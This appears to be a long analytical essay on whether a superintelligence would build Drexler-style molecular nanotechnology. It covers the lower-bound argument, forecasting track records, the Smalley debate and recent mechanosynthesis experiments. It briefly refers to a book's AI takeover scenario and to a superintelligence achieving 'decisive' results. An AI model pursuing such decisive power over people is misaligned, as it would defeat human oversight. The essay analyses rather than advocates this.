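The respirocyte's computer comes from *Nanosystems*, where Drexler designed computers made of sliding rods. A knob on one rod either blocks a crossing rod or lets it pass, so each rod can act as a switch for another.

Drexler chose rods because in 1992 a mechanical computer a few atoms thick was easier to analyse than an electronic one, not because he thought they were the best way to compute. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas estimates how much slower rods would be. A mechanical signal travels through diamond at about the speed of sound in that material, some 10 kilometres per second, but an electronic one can approach the speed of light. Rods might need about 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to switch, and electronic devices could be a thousand to ten thousand times faster.

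Later designs improved on several of Drexler's figures. Four years after *Nanosystems*, Drexler and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle analysed a system for reversible computing, which saves energy by not erasing information. They calculated that it would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation than *Nanosystems* had estimated, though they took less care to be conservative. *Nanosystems* also sketched a robot arm made of millions of atoms, whereas a later atom-by-atom design for a similar machine needed 2,596.

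Improvements like these confirm that the original figures were lower bounds, but they also make the rod computer a poor guess at what a superintelligence would use. An exploratory engineer picks the mechanism that is easiest to understand, even if a builder would pick another because it works better. The more conservative the design, the more it is likely to differ from what a builder would choose. So *Nanosystems* is not a catalogue of future products, even if every calculation in it is correct.

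### The lower-bound argument

Exploratory engineering can still help to predict what a superintelligence will achieve. Call some option X, and suppose that:

1. X is feasible.
2. The agent knows about X.
3. The agent can carry out X in time, with the resources it has.
4. The agent expects X to be worth *v* by the standard of its own goals, after subtracting all costs and risks.
5. The agent is competent: it compares the options it knows about and takes the one it expects to be worth most.

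It follows that the agent will do something it expects to be worth at least *v*. In symbols, if *A* is the set of options the agent considers and E[*U*(*a*)] is the value it expects from option *a*, then

max E[*U*(*a*)] over all *a* in *A* ≥ E[*U*(X)] = *v*,

because X is itself a member of *A*. The agent either does X or has found something it likes at least as well.

Suppose a medical system wants to keep people alive for four hours after their hearts stop. If it could make respirocytes in time, we could expect it to keep most of them alive, but not necessarily with respirocytes. It would use respirocytes unless it had a better idea, which might be to cool the patients, give them a drug that cuts their need for oxygen, pass their blood through a machine beside the bed, or do something that no doctor has considered.

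An alternative only has to be slightly better than X to displace it. If X is worth 100 and the agent discovers an alternative worth 101, the lower bound rises by only 1%, but the agent drops X. Finding more options can't lower the value of the best one, but it does make it more likely that one of them is better than X. Greater intelligence therefore tends to make the lower bound safer and the agent less likely to choose X, unless X is close to the best that physics allows.

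The bound applies to the value of the result, not to how advanced the technology is, and people easily confuse the two. Yudkowsky and Soares at one point argue carefully that if a superintelligence could build machines that are to cells what aeroplanes are to birds, whatever it actually did would be "at least that decisive", though it might prefer a faster and more efficient method. A few lines later, they expect it to find "some technology at least as powerful as nanotech", which is a stronger claim and needs separate support. A simpler method might achieve the same result, just as someone who could build a machine to open any safe might find it easier to ask the owner for the key.

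Each premise needs its own evidence. The second is easy to satisfy for anything in print, since a system that has read *Nanosystems* knows about Drexler's proposals. The fourth depends on the agent's goals, which can't be inferred from its intelligence. Most of the doubt is about the first and third. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that X is feasible, 90% sure that the system could then carry it out in time, and 80% sure that it would be worth *v*. The probability that all three hold is about 65%. A second, independent option with the same odds raises the chance that at least one of them supports the bound to 88%. The second option adds much less if both depend on placing atoms exactly.

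An agent that chooses among many uncertain options will tend to pick one it has overrated, because overrating an option makes the agent more likely to pick it. The result may then be worth less than *v*. The risk is smaller for an agent with accurate estimates, and an agent that knows about the problem can lower its estimates for the options it rates highest. Still, the argument guarantees only that the choice is good in the agent's own judgment, not that the outcome will be good.

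### Clear visions and short distances

Hanson raised the best-known objection to Drexler's wider forecasts in a 2013 blog post, *My Critique Of Drexler*. He thought little of the engineering in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong, and he agreed that physical law allows manufacturing far beyond anything that exists. But he warned against confusing "a clear vision with a short distance." He said Drexler expected the technology to arrive soon and suddenly, and that Drexler's only argument for this was that a finished molecular factory could make things quickly.

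Hanson thought people would have to work through many intermediate technologies, and he read Drexler as expecting to bypass them. Jet planes can circle the world in a couple of days, but that didn't let the first industrial nation build them immediately or take over the world. Drexler's physics is compatible with steady growth for a few more centuries until people reach the limits he described, and equally compatible with progress slowing to a tenth of its present rate and continuing for millennia.

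Hanson guessed that the world had come 10% to 30% of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration. At a constant pace, the rest would take 243 years if the figure is 10% and 63 years if it is 30%. Hanson guessed one to three centuries and asked for better numbers. It is hard to know what "30% of the way" to an unbuilt technology would mean.

A commenter on the post replied that the estimate is plausible if human minds do the work, but that machine intelligence could make progress much faster. This is a fair reply, and Hanson's extrapolation can't rule it out because no past period had such researchers. But the reply doesn't show that the technology is close. It replaces a guess about the speed of human progress with a guess about how much a better thinker could speed it up, and that speedup depends partly on how long the necessary experiments take.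 Yudkowsky and Soares think the obstacles are mostly intellectual and expect the testing to be fairly short.

In the third premise of the lower-bound argument, it matters how soon a system could carry out an option. An option that it could carry out only 80 years from now puts no useful bound on what it will do this year, and the design alone doesn't show how long the delay will be. Muehlhauser and Hibbard give other examples of exploratory engineering, and the delays differ widely. Alan Turing described the powers and limits of computing machines in the 1930s, and engineers built general-purpose computers within about a decade. Researchers began working out algorithms and error correction for quantum computers in the 1980s, and thirty years later they still lacked the hardware to run most of them.

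### Feynman's cube

The physicist Richard Feynman made a famous forecast of this sort in his 1959 lecture "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". He pointed out that known physics would allow all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to be written on the head of a pin. He then estimated that all the books in the world contained about 10¹⁵ bits. Allowing a generous 100 atoms per bit, he calculated that they would fit in a cube 1/200 of an inch wide, the size of a barely visible speck of dust.

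Anyone can check the arithmetic. Storing the books' 10¹⁵ bits at 100 atoms per bit takes 10¹⁷ atoms, and a copper cube 0.127 millimetres on a side contains about 1.7 × 10¹⁷. Feynman also knew that storage this dense was possible, because the DNA in living cells uses about 50 atoms per bit, half of what he had allowed.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare Feynman's figure with a 2-terabyte microSD card. The part that stores the data is about 0.6 millimetres on a side and holds 17.6 trillion bits, 1/57 of what Feynman wanted. They say he came within three orders of magnitude of what engineers later achieved. But a cube 0.6 millimetres wide has about 105 times the volume of Feynman's, so the card stores roughly 1/6,000 as much per unit of volume as he wanted, a gap closer to four orders of magnitude.

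Even so, it was a remarkable forecast. Feynman gave the lecture six years before Gordon Moore described the chip-making trend that became Moore's law, and the card holds about ten million times as much as the largest vacuum-tube computers of the 1950s. But the lecture forecast only what people could do. Engineers had not reached his density more than sixty years later, and he did not predict when they would. He also admitted that he had no clear idea how people would make or use very small machines.

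*The Nanotechnology Revolution*, in The New Atlantis, describes two $1,000 prizes that Feynman offered for miniaturization. One was for an electric motor no more than 1/64 of an inch on any side, and the other was for shrinking a page of text 25,000 times, the scale needed to fit an encyclopaedia on a pinhead. He hoped the motor would force someone to invent a new way of making things. Within a year, the engineer William McLellan had built one by hand with a microscope and ordinary fine tools. Feynman was right that such a small motor could be made, but making it didn't require the new methods he had hoped for. In 1985, Tom Newman, a graduate student at Stanford, wrote the page of text with an electron beam. In 2007, Israeli scientists printed the whole Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead.

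### The record of technology forecasts

Tsiolkovsky and Feynman are famous because they were right, so we can learn little from their success about how often such forecasts succeed. A fairer test starts with a list drawn up in advance. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought likely by the end of the century. When Richard Albright went back to the list in 2002, judges rated fewer than half of the forecasts as correct overall, but about 80% of those on computers and communications. Open Philanthropy, reviewing the history of long-range forecasting, considered Albright's method reasonable enough that scoring the list again would add little.

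Computer chips were getting cheaper and faster at a steady rate, so many things that people wanted from computers became practical one after another. Other fields had no comparable trend. Albright's result therefore supports forecasts that extend a measured trend in an underlying technology more than it supports predictions of technologies that still lack one.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky asked whether people can say anything useful about the world 30 or more years ahead. He had the consultancy Arb Research collect and grade old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov got about half of his right, including many that weren't obvious at the time. Clarke had a similar score, but his correct predictions were less impressive. Heinlein got about 35% right, which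 Karnofsky called bad. Karnofsky thought the overall record was fine, especially since these writers had put much less work into their predictions than people now put into forecasts about AI.

The grading was open to dispute. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that space travel was much less than fifty years away. The graders marked this wrong, and the first commenter on the post objected. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, so Heinlein was right if sending up a few astronauts counts as space travel, but wrong if he meant that ordinary people would be able to buy tickets.

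The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much gloomier conclusion the same year. He wanted to learn which methods of prediction worked. To avoid selecting people for their success, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and took those whose predictions were old enough to check. Most had done very badly. He gave Kurzweil a score of 7%, whereas Karnofsky, relying on two earlier analyses, had judged Kurzweil's record somewhere between mediocre and fine. The people who did well mostly had detailed knowledge of the subject, while those who applied one or two big ideas to everything did poorly. Luu took these results as evidence against current efforts to plan for the distant future.

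Karnofsky and Luu examined different people and graded them by different standards, so their scores don't directly contradict each other. A percentage also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Someone who predicts only that the sun will rise scores 100%, while 50% on a list of surprising inventions could be excellent. Luu's finding about detailed knowledge is more useful here, because exploratory engineering at its best consists almost entirely of such knowledge.

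These reviews also mostly test claims that something *will* exist, often by a certain date, whereas exploratory engineers claim only that it *could*. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates the two. After tracking down many old predictions, its author had the impression that futurists were far better than educated opinion at judging what would become feasible, provided they respected known physics. They were often too optimistic about dates and showed little ability to foresee the details of the technology or its long-term social effects. This impression doesn't come from a systematic survey, which the author said would be expensive, but it fits the other evidence well. Tsiolkovsky and Feynman were right about feasibility, and the lists with dates did worse.

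Predictions that a technology is feasible are hard to prove wrong. If someone says that a machine is possible and an engineer builds it, the forecaster was right. If nobody builds it, the forecaster can always say that nobody has yet. However, a single working example refutes a claim that something is impossible. Lord Kelvin's scepticism about heavier-than-air flight is a standard example. Histories of technology will therefore contain many refuted sceptics and few refuted enthusiasts, even if the two groups were equally good judges.

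In 1986 Drexler forecast a worldwide hypertext system within about a decade, and the World Wide Web arrived on time. In 1995 he was one of seven futurists who made predictions for the next thirty years or so, and he came last when someone later scored them. He had expected full assemblers, revived cryonics patients and uploaded minds by 2026. These misses are good evidence against trusting his dates, but much weaker evidence that the machines are impossible. Phoenix argues that a scientist who thinks they are impossible should either point to a specific error in the calculations or admit to not knowing. That is a fair demand for the parts Drexler worked out in detail, such as his bearings and rods, but where he left only a sketch, a critic may find no error because there is too little to check.

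## Would a superintelligence build molecular nanotechnology?

Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler's proposal to manufacture things with machines that place molecules in exact positions, is the technology people most often expect a superintelligence to build. Scientists have argued about it since the 1980s, often misunderstanding each other because the dispute combines three separate questions: whether such machines are physically possible, whether a superintelligence could then develop them quickly starting from today's laboratories, and whether it would prefer to build something else even if it could.

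### The case from living cells

Yudkowsky and Soares make a detailed case on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starting with the machines inside cells. A flow of protons turns the rotor in ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes chemical fuel, much as a stream turns a water wheel. Bacteria swim with a propeller driven by a molecular motor. Kinesin, a protein with two "feet", hauls cargo along fibres in nerve cells at up to 200 steps a second. A single-celled alga is in effect a solar-powered factory about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and a population can double in less than a day. These examples show that at least some molecular machines are possible and that a microscopic factory can copy itself.

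The next step is that engineers could do much better than cells, as they already have at larger scales. Aircraft carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds, at more than ten times the speed. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this by the way evolution searches. Every new feature starts as a copying error in an old one, and even a very useful error spreads slowly. The usual approximation is

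generations needed ≈ 2 ln(*N*) / *s*,

where *N* is the size of the population and *s* is the advantage the mutation gives. With a 3% advantage, which is large, and a population of 100,000, this comes to 768 generations. The mutation also has only about a 6% chance of spreading at all. (The website gives 2,763 generations for a population of a million, but that is the figure for a 1% advantage. At 3% it should be 921.)

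Evolution also has trouble making several changes at once. If a device needs five genes and a tenth of the population has each one, only one individual in 100,000 has all five. The nerve from a giraffe's brain to its larynx runs down the neck, loops around the aorta and goes back up, about fifteen feet in all, because a direct route would need several changes that do no good separately. An engineer can design the whole machine before building it. A robot arm for placing atoms is useless until it is complete, so evolution would be unlikely to produce one even if it were fairly easy to build.

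The last part of the case concerns materials. Proteins are soft, whereas every carbon atom inside a diamond has strong bonds to four neighbours. Yudkowsky and Soares compare ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of Lego bricks and hoping that some join, and making proteins to joining small preassembled sets. They compare mechanosynthesis, which makes chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting parts, to placing each brick by hand. Mechanosynthesis would allow parts such as a gear in *Nanosystems* with about 3,500 atoms, a third as many as a molecule of haemoglobin.

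Cells prove that machines made of soft protein work in water, and the limits of evolution are a good reason to think that better machines are possible. But no organism contains a factory made of diamond, so biology can't prove that one would work. The case that it would relies on Drexler's calculations and on laboratory experiments.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim less than their critics sometimes suppose. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could work out how to build molecular nanotechnology, but they add that it might well do something else first. They use nanotechnology only to illustrate a minimum, as in the lower-bound argument. They say their book doesn't depend on the guess, and its takeover story doesn't assume a general ability to build things atom by atom. Still, an option sets a minimum only if it is feasible and within reach, so the technical dispute matters even to someone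 who doesn't expect a superintelligence to choose nanotechnology.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The most famous critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a football-shaped carbon molecule. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that Drexler's assemblers faced two fundamental problems. The first was "fat fingers". A chemical reaction depends on ten or so atoms close together, and a machine that controlled them all would need more fingers than could fit into the space. The second was "sticky fingers". An atom that bonded to a finger firmly enough to be carried would not come off at its destination.

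Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, retells the debate with sympathy for Drexler. Drexler answered that his machines don't need a finger for every atom. The tool is a molecule whose internal bonds hold a reactive group in position at its end. Perhaps three atoms, rather than ten, have to fit into the tight space. As for stickiness, experimenters had already picked up single atoms and put them down again.

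The two men's last exchange appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Enzymes do this kind of controlled chemistry in water, and by then the two were also arguing about whether it could work elsewhere. Smalley complained that Drexler's talk of runaway self-copying machines was frightening children, and Drexler called for research on complete systems. Rintamaki thinks Drexler had the better of the argument, but American government money went almost entirely to the kind of nanoscale chemistry that Smalley favoured. Slow progress over the following decades is therefore not strong evidence against assemblers, because very few laboratories tried to build them.

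The sticky-finger objection is that a tool would bond too strongly to the atoms it places to let them go, but whether this happens depends on the particular atoms involved. When a tool presses a pair of carbon atoms onto a surface, the pair bonds to the surface while it is still attached to the tool. As the tool pulls back, one of the bonds has to break. The carbon stays behind if its bond to the tool is the weaker one. Otherwise, the tool takes the carbon away again or tears a piece out of the surface.

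Early calculations gave conflicting results. Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle designed a cage-like tool to place pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. In one set of simulations, a version with germanium atoms at its tip failed to leave the carbon on the diamond four times out of five, and a version with silicon failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time.

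### Surfaces, heat and water

Richard Jones, a physicist who wrote the nanotechnology book *Soft Machines* and a blog of the same name, made a more moderate criticism in the mid-2000s. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he agreed that machines the size of single molecules are possible, since cells are full of them. He found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* and thought it reflected the science of its time well. But he objected that later research had overtaken some of its estimates, and that many vital parts were still "black boxes" because Drexler had described what they would do but not how they would work.

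Jones thought Drexler's supporters seriously underestimated two features of the nanoscale. Surfaces attract each other strongly, and heat keeps everything in motion. If a spring of stiffness *k* holds a tool in place, heat typically shakes the tool by a distance of

*x* = √(*k*_B*T* / *k*),

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre keeps the shaking to about 0.02 nanometres, an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond in diamond. With a softer mounting of 0.1 newtons per metre, the tool would wander by 0.2 nanometres, more than the length of the bond, and would often hit the wrong atom. This is why Drexler wanted stiff materials. Cooling the machine to 4 degrees above absolute zero cuts the shaking by a factor of nearly nine, even with the soft mounting.

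A factory could keep its moving parts cold or in a sealed vacuum, so Jones's objection counts most against products that have to work in the open, where he said the problems would be worst. A medical robot such as Freitas's artificial red blood cell would have to work in warm, salty water full of proteins that stick to surfaces. Manufacturers make computer chips in a vacuum for use in ordinary air, but the chips have no exposed moving parts.

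Philip Moriarty, an experimental physicist at the University of Nottingham, raised a different problem in the comments under Jones's post. Atoms at the surface of a crystal have fewer neighbours than those inside, and in most materials they shift and pair up in new ways. Adding or removing one atom may therefore cause others to move. Hydrogen-coated diamond is one of the few surfaces that stay as they are, so Moriarty thought Drexler had chosen his example well, but he expected every other material to bring its own problems.

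Phoenix, Drexler's defender, replied that for many purposes the choice of chemistry matters less than being able to engineer properly with rigid, predictable parts. He mentioned superlubricity, the very low friction between two hard surfaces whose atoms don't line up. Physicists have measured this effect between layers of graphite, though mostly at speeds far below those of Drexler's bearings, so the measurements support his principle better than his figures. On the general point, Moriarty answered that every design depends on a few basic chemical steps that nobody had shown to work.

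### Does "static cling" hold protein together?

Yudkowsky and Soares write that proteins are weak because the forces that fold them are "the molecular equivalent of static cling". Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes about half an attojoule (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule). They say the folding forces are at best ten times weaker, and possibly hundreds or thousands of times weaker. The typical energy of heat at body temperature is about 0.004 attojoules, less than a hundredth of what it takes to break a carbon–carbon bond, so heat hardly ever breaks one but can easily undo a contact a hundred times weaker. They add that weak folding suits evolution, because a small mutation then tends to alter a protein slightly rather than ruin it.

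A computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations objected in 2023 that this description is false. Strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, run the length of every protein chain, and in many proteins they also link one part of the chain to another. A protein that unfolds when heated will often refold as it cools, because the chain is still intact. Enzymes also work partly because they are flexible. Yudkowsky replied that he was simplifying the chemistry for a general audience, and that a more complicated metaphor would add nothing to the point that much stronger materials are possible.

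The two sides disagree little about the facts. The companion website's footnotes mention both the strong backbone and the strong links between chains, and its main text cites bone and wood as examples of living things building with strong bonds. The critic agrees that diamond is stronger than protein. A protein works only while it keeps its shape, and mostly weak forces hold that shape, so Yudkowsky and Soares have identified a real limit on how much heat and force protein machines can stand. But a diamond machine would not necessarily be better at everything proteins do. An enzyme that has to close around a molecule, change shape and release it may get little benefit from being as hard as diamond.

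### The Nanofactory Collaboration

In the early 2000s, Freitas and Merkle set up the Nanofactory Collaboration to build an assembler. Its plan had four stages. The researchers would first demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, then assemble complex structures under program control, then run vast numbers of these operations in parallel, and finally build a factory that could make many products, including another factory. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

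Almost everything the project published was theoretical. Moriarty's was the only experimental group to join, and it began work on diamond in 2008. After ten months it had a few blurred images. The microscopes used for this work scan a surface with a very sharp tip, and the last few atoms of the tip often get damaged. On silicon, an experimenter can restore the tip by pressing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. The group turned to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch out of surface atoms.

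The physicist who objected to "static cling" also reviewed this record in 2023, and concluded that the field was more or less dead and had barely reached its first stage. The reviewer guessed that, at the current rate of research, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. The review usefully corrected people who spoke of diamond nanorobots as if only the details were missing. But it relied on published work, and some of the research was by then private. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought Nanofactory Corporation in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies, according to a scientist's biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. Freitas and Merkle have co-written recent papers from CBN Nano Technologies.

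### What the experiments have achieved

Researchers have been moving individual atoms since at least 1990, when a team at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on cold nickel. Xenon barely bonds to anything, so they were pushing atoms around more than doing chemistry. In 2003, a Japanese group used purely mechanical force to lift single silicon atoms out of a silicon surface and put them back, at 78 kelvin. Rintamaki considers this one of the most important experiments in the field. But IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* reports that Moriarty said at a public debate in 2005 that there had still not been "a single mechanosynthesis experiment". He meant the first step of Drexler's programme, pulling a hydrogen atom off diamond.

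One obstacle was that nobody knew exactly which atoms were at the end of a metal tip. CBN got around this by reversing the microscope's usual arrangement. The moving part is a tiny silicon pyramid, and its clean, flat top is the building site. The sharp points are molecules standing on the surface opposite. *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) introduced molecules of this sort, which bond to silicon and hold a small carbon group ready to react. As the pyramid passes over a molecule, the microscope produces an image of the building site. The same molecule can then serve as a tool, and the next one can be used to inspect the result.

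In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues used this method to remove hydrogen atoms from silicon. They first raise the voltage gradually until a protective iodine atom comes off the end of the molecule. They then line the molecule up with one chosen hydrogen atom, turn the voltage off, and push the two surfaces together in steps of 0.05 nanometres. When the surfaces are far apart, the hydrogen would have to cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts, far more than heat can supply at such a low temperature. As the surfaces get closer, the barrier disappears and the hydrogen jumps across. This worked in 27 of 28 trials.

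The next step was to add material. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) removed two hydrogen atoms to make a reactive spot, then placed a pair of carbon atoms on it. They arranged nine such pairs in an X. They also placed one pair on top of another, which formed a new carbon–carbon bond and a four-atom chain that chemists had not reported before. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used a redesigned tool to pull atoms out of bare silicon.

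| Operation | Experimenters | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove one hydrogen atom | Barrera and colleagues | 27 of 28 |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared spot | Cowie and colleagues | 184 of 197 |
| Place a second pair beside it | Cowie and colleagues | 71 of 73 |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | Cowie and colleagues | 45 of 49 |
| Extend the other pair to four atoms | Cowie and colleagues | 27 of 32 |
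| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | Blue and colleagues | 107 of 197 |
| Remove a silicon atom, redesigned tool, 4 K | Blue and colleagues | 63 of 63 |
| Remove a silicon atom, redesigned tool, 77 K | Blue and colleagues | 100 of 100 |

These results come close to settling the argument about sticky fingers. The same tool deposited its carbon 93% of the time on a prepared spot but only 54% on bare silicon, where it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Blue and colleagues calculated that the carbon's bonds to the tool and to the surface are almost equally strong, at about 5.21 and 5.18 electronvolts. When they replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon with another carbon atom, the bond to the tool rose to 5.49 electronvolts. They also shortened the tool's legs. The new tool never released its carbon, and it pulled out a silicon atom every time. So Smalley had described a real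 difficulty, but chemists can design around it and even make use of it. *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary in a cryonics newsletter, reaches the same conclusion. Its readers hope that future medicine will revive them, so they have an interest in the matter, but the figures support the commentary on this point.

The experiments also support Moriarty's warning about surfaces. After the experimenters removed two neighbouring silicon atoms, the remaining atoms sometimes rearranged themselves, even at 4 K.

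How far this is from manufacturing depends heavily on errors. If each step works 93% of the time, nine steps will all succeed about half the time, but a thousand steps will do so about three times in 10³². Even 100 successes in 100 attempts would not rule out a 3% failure rate, since a tool that fails that often would produce such a run about one time in twenty. Building anything large will therefore require a way to find and fix mistakes. The microscope can check every step, and Blue and colleagues once removed a stray silicon atom left by an earlier step, but every common fault would need to be repairable.

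Each tool also works only once, and the tools are used one at a time, in a vacuum and at very low temperatures. CBN holds patents on parts of the method and keeps the underlying data private, so other laboratories will have to repeat the work to check it. Rintamaki lists five milestones toward Drexler's goal: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. CBN has reached the first and started on the second.

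### Could a superintelligence get there soon?

*Nanosystems* describes devices that each perform a million operations a second and together make a kilogram of product in under three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation places one atom, a single device would need more than a trillion years, and finishing in three hours would take some 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. Assemblers are supposed to reach such numbers by building more assemblers. Yudkowsky and Soares mention factories that double in number every hour. At that rate, one factory would become more than 5 × 10¹⁵ in 53 hours.

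Almost all the time would therefore go into making the first one. Even the slimmed-down version of Drexler's robot arm has 2,596 atoms, 144 times as many as CBN's carbon X, and it would have to be three-dimensional and able to move. To work as a factory, the arm would also need power, instructions, a supply of raw material and some way to get new tools.

A superintelligence could speed up parts of this. Blue and colleagues transformed their tool by changing its central atom and its legs, and a better chemist might quickly think of many such changes. Machines can also take over the slow work at the microscope. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have built an AI system that manipulates individual molecules to make materials with atomic precision, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). But the two bonds in the original tool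 were so close in strength that Blue and colleagues couldn't calculate which would break and had to test it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to need fairly little testing, while the head of a nanotechnology company, replying to the 2023 review, expected years of laboratory work whether a person or a machine did the thinking.

Drexler, like Yudkowsky and Soares, had in mind starting with protein machines and working up to machines made of harder materials. An advantage of this route is that ribosomes already exist in enormous numbers and build proteins from genetic instructions. But Jones pointed out that nobody had explained how to get from soft machines in water to hard ones in a vacuum. The CBN experiments don't show how to make that transition, because they start with hard materials.

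The 60-year guess from 2023 now looks less reliable. It assumed the research would continue at its existing pace, but within three years experimenters had placed carbon where they wanted it and joined one piece to another. They are still far from building a factory. The guess was also about human researchers, so it is of little use for predicting how long a superintelligence would take. It might need 60 years, five or one, and nobody has a good way to choose between those figures.

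### Would it be the best choice?

A superintelligence that could build Drexler's machines within a few years would still compare them with everything else it could build in that time. Jones doubted that they would be the best choice in the fields he thought most important. Diamond's main advantage is its strength and stiffness, which matter a great deal for a spacecraft but much less for processing information, storing energy or treating disease. In those fields, he expected softer technologies, some of them close to biology, to have a greater effect sooner. A commenter on his post added that the fair comparison is with the rival technologies that will exist when assemblers arrive, not with today's.

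Living cells are a particularly strong alternative to assemblers, because they already do much of what makes assemblers attractive. They can copy themselves, run on sunlight, and build solid material largely out of air. A designer who understood cells well enough could change what they make, and might get most of the benefit without building machines out of diamond. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether the machines they have in mind would be wet, dry, or something in between.

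The 2023 reviewer argued that if nanofactories are possible at all, they probably won't be made of diamond-like materials, because there are so many others. The number of alternatives is weak evidence by itself, since Drexler and Freitas chose diamond for its unusual strength. Laboratory results support the conclusion better. Moriarty's group made little progress on diamond and did much better on silicon, and all of CBN's successes have been on silicon. Phoenix would not count this as a defeat, because he sees molecular manufacturing as building with rigid parts and exact chemical bonds, which doesn't depend on one material. This broader definition makes the prediction more likely to come true but less informative about what the machines would look like.

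The answer may also change with time. A system that had just become much more capable than people could use existing chip factories, chemical plants and biology laboratories, which would usually be quicker than inventing a new way to make things. If it later wanted materials close to the limits of strength or computers close to the limits of efficiency, it would have a strong reason to control where each atom goes, because misplaced atoms often make real materials weaker than perfect ones. It might do this with robot arms and conveyor belts a few nanometres long, as Drexler drew them, or it might grow its products like crystals or assemble them with something like enzymes.

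## Do independent inventors arrive at the same technologies?

If able inventors who work separately usually arrive at the same machines, a superintelligence would probably build much of what human engineers have already imagined. Otherwise, we couldn't tell from its capability alone whether it would favour, for example, a robot arm or an enzyme, both of which can put an atom where a builder wants it.

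### Technological completion

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) argued for convergence with his "Technological Completion Conjecture". He proposed that if scientific and technological work never effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, research funding affects which capabilities come first, but neglected ones still arrive later, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and knowledge make the direct route easy enough to need very little effort.

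Bostrom's conjecture is about what technology can do, not how it works. He leaves room for "bifurcation points", where history could take either of two paths and lead to quite different technological systems. He says the conjecture could fail if a possible technology were too hard to develop however long people tried, or if people could develop it but never did. A civilisation that has a capability may still decide not to use it.

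Bostrom calls the end of this process technological maturity, meaning capabilities close to the most that physics permits. Two mature civilisations would have nearly the same capabilities, whatever order they acquired them in, but they could differ enormously before then. If 40 capabilities are possible, there are about 848 million different sets of ten that a system could have developed, but only one set of all 40. The conjecture is therefore more useful for predicting a superintelligence's technology after a million years than in its first decade.

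In a later paper, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing which will turn out to be dangerous. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that this makes technology look far too random. Engineers develop, test and improve each invention in steps they can explain, usually starting from neighbouring technologies, so he thinks people could map the possible technologies in advance. He compares this to the way a good car mechanic has a mental map of which parts do what without knowing every part in detail. Such a map is plausible for technologies a few steps from existing ones, but one drawn in the eleventh century would have left out the air conditioner, which depends on facts that nobody knew yet. Ćirković also says that a map can show where it is safe to go but can't guarantee that anyone will get there.

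### Shared limits and different designs

Yudkowsky and Soares go further than Bostrom. On the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that a superintelligence's technology would run close to the physical limits. They are right that this is easier to predict than the exact technologies. Physical limits are the same for every inventor, and a system that could always use more energy or computing would keep gaining by moving towards them. But a system with modest aims might stop much earlier, because the last few percent of performance can take more effort than they are worth.

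Reaching the same limit doesn't require the same machine. A heat engine takes in heat at a high temperature *T*_h, turns some of it into work and gives off the rest at a lower temperature *T*_c. The largest fraction it can turn into work is

1 − *T*_c / *T*_h,

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine running between 900 and 300 kelvin can therefore convert at most two-thirds of its heat, whether it uses steam, hot air or a solid that produces electricity when one side is warmer than the other. The French engineer Sadi Carnot found the reason in 1824. If one ideal engine could beat another, the better one could drive the other backwards as a refrigerator, and the pair would move heat from cold to hot without any outside work, which is impossible. His argument covers every design equally, so the limit it establishes can't help anyone choose between them.

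The companion website gives a larger example. A civilisation that wanted a star's energy could surround the star with solar collectors, or extract its hydrogen and fuse it in purpose-built reactors. Engineers call the second method star lifting. Two superintelligences might both get nearly all the energy that physics allows while using different methods.

### Simultaneous inventions

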